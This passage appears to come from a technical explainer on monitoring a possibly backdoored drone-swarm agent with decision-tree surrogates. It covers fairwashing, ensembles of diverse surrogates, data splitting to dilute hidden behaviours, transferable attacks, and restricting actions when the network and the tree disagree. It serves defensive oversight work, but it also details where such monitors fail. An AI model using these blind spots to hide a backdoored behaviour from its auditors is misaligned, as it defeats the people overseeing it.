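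The people who built the agent should not choose its surrogate. An independent auditor can choose the surrogate tree's features, depth and training method before seeing any results, which prevents a developer from training many trees and picking the one that makes the agent look best. Testing the surrogate on independent states is not enough, since fairwashed surrogates also did well on new data.

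Auditors should keep the test states secret and include unusual ones, such as clustered launches. But secrecy does not make a rare trigger easier to find.

### Using several surrogates

Using several surrogates can reduce false alarms. Suppose three trees each disagree with the network in 2.1% of states, and the alarm sounds only when at least two do. If their mistakes were independent, the alarm would sound in about 0.13% of states, or 1.3 times per mission instead of 21. But if two thirds of each tree's mistakes come from a feature that all three lack, the rate stays at about 1.4%, or 14 alarms per mission. The surrogates should therefore differ in their features and form as well as their training data.

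Training each surrogate on separate data also makes it less likely that most of them will learn a hidden behaviour. For example, engineers could train 50 trees on 20 missions each instead of one tree on all 1,000. If the behaviour occurs once in 100 missions, about 41 of the trees will have no example of it in their training data, so the majority should still predict the ordinary action. However, each tree will learn less about everything else.

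Even very different surrogates can fail on the same inputs. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves that every classification task allows at least one of a watermark (a hidden behaviour that identifies a model's maker), a defence against misleading inputs, or a transferable attack, whose inputs look ordinary but fool every model that a defender with given resources could train. Under the paper's assumptions, a defender facing an attacker with a computing budget of T needs about T² to build a defence whenever one exists. This suggests that a few trees trained with little compute may not be enough protection against a determined attacker.

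### Limiting the agent's actions when they disagree

Engineers can also limit the damage without knowing why the two models disagree. Whenever a drone's network and its tree choose different actions, the system could limit the drone to a short list of actions, such as staying put or moving away from the nearest drone. The network could still choose from this list, so it would not be redundant, as it would be if the system used the tree's action every time the two disagreed.

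At every step, the drone would then take either the tree's action or one from the list. Engineers could check both with software, assuming the worst possible sequence of choices rather than the network's actual behaviour. If the system passed, the result would hold for any network, including one with a backdoor, and would not depend on fidelity. A hidden behaviour that copied the tree's mistakes would cause no disagreement, but the check would already have covered those mistakes.

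Every action on the list has to be safe in every state where the network might use it, and even staying put is not always safe. The network could also waste an entire mission using only permitted actions. Calculating the worst case for five drones at once may take too much computation. The check covers only harms that engineers have defined in advance, and it needs a readable surrogate for the whole policy, which nobody has for a large language model.
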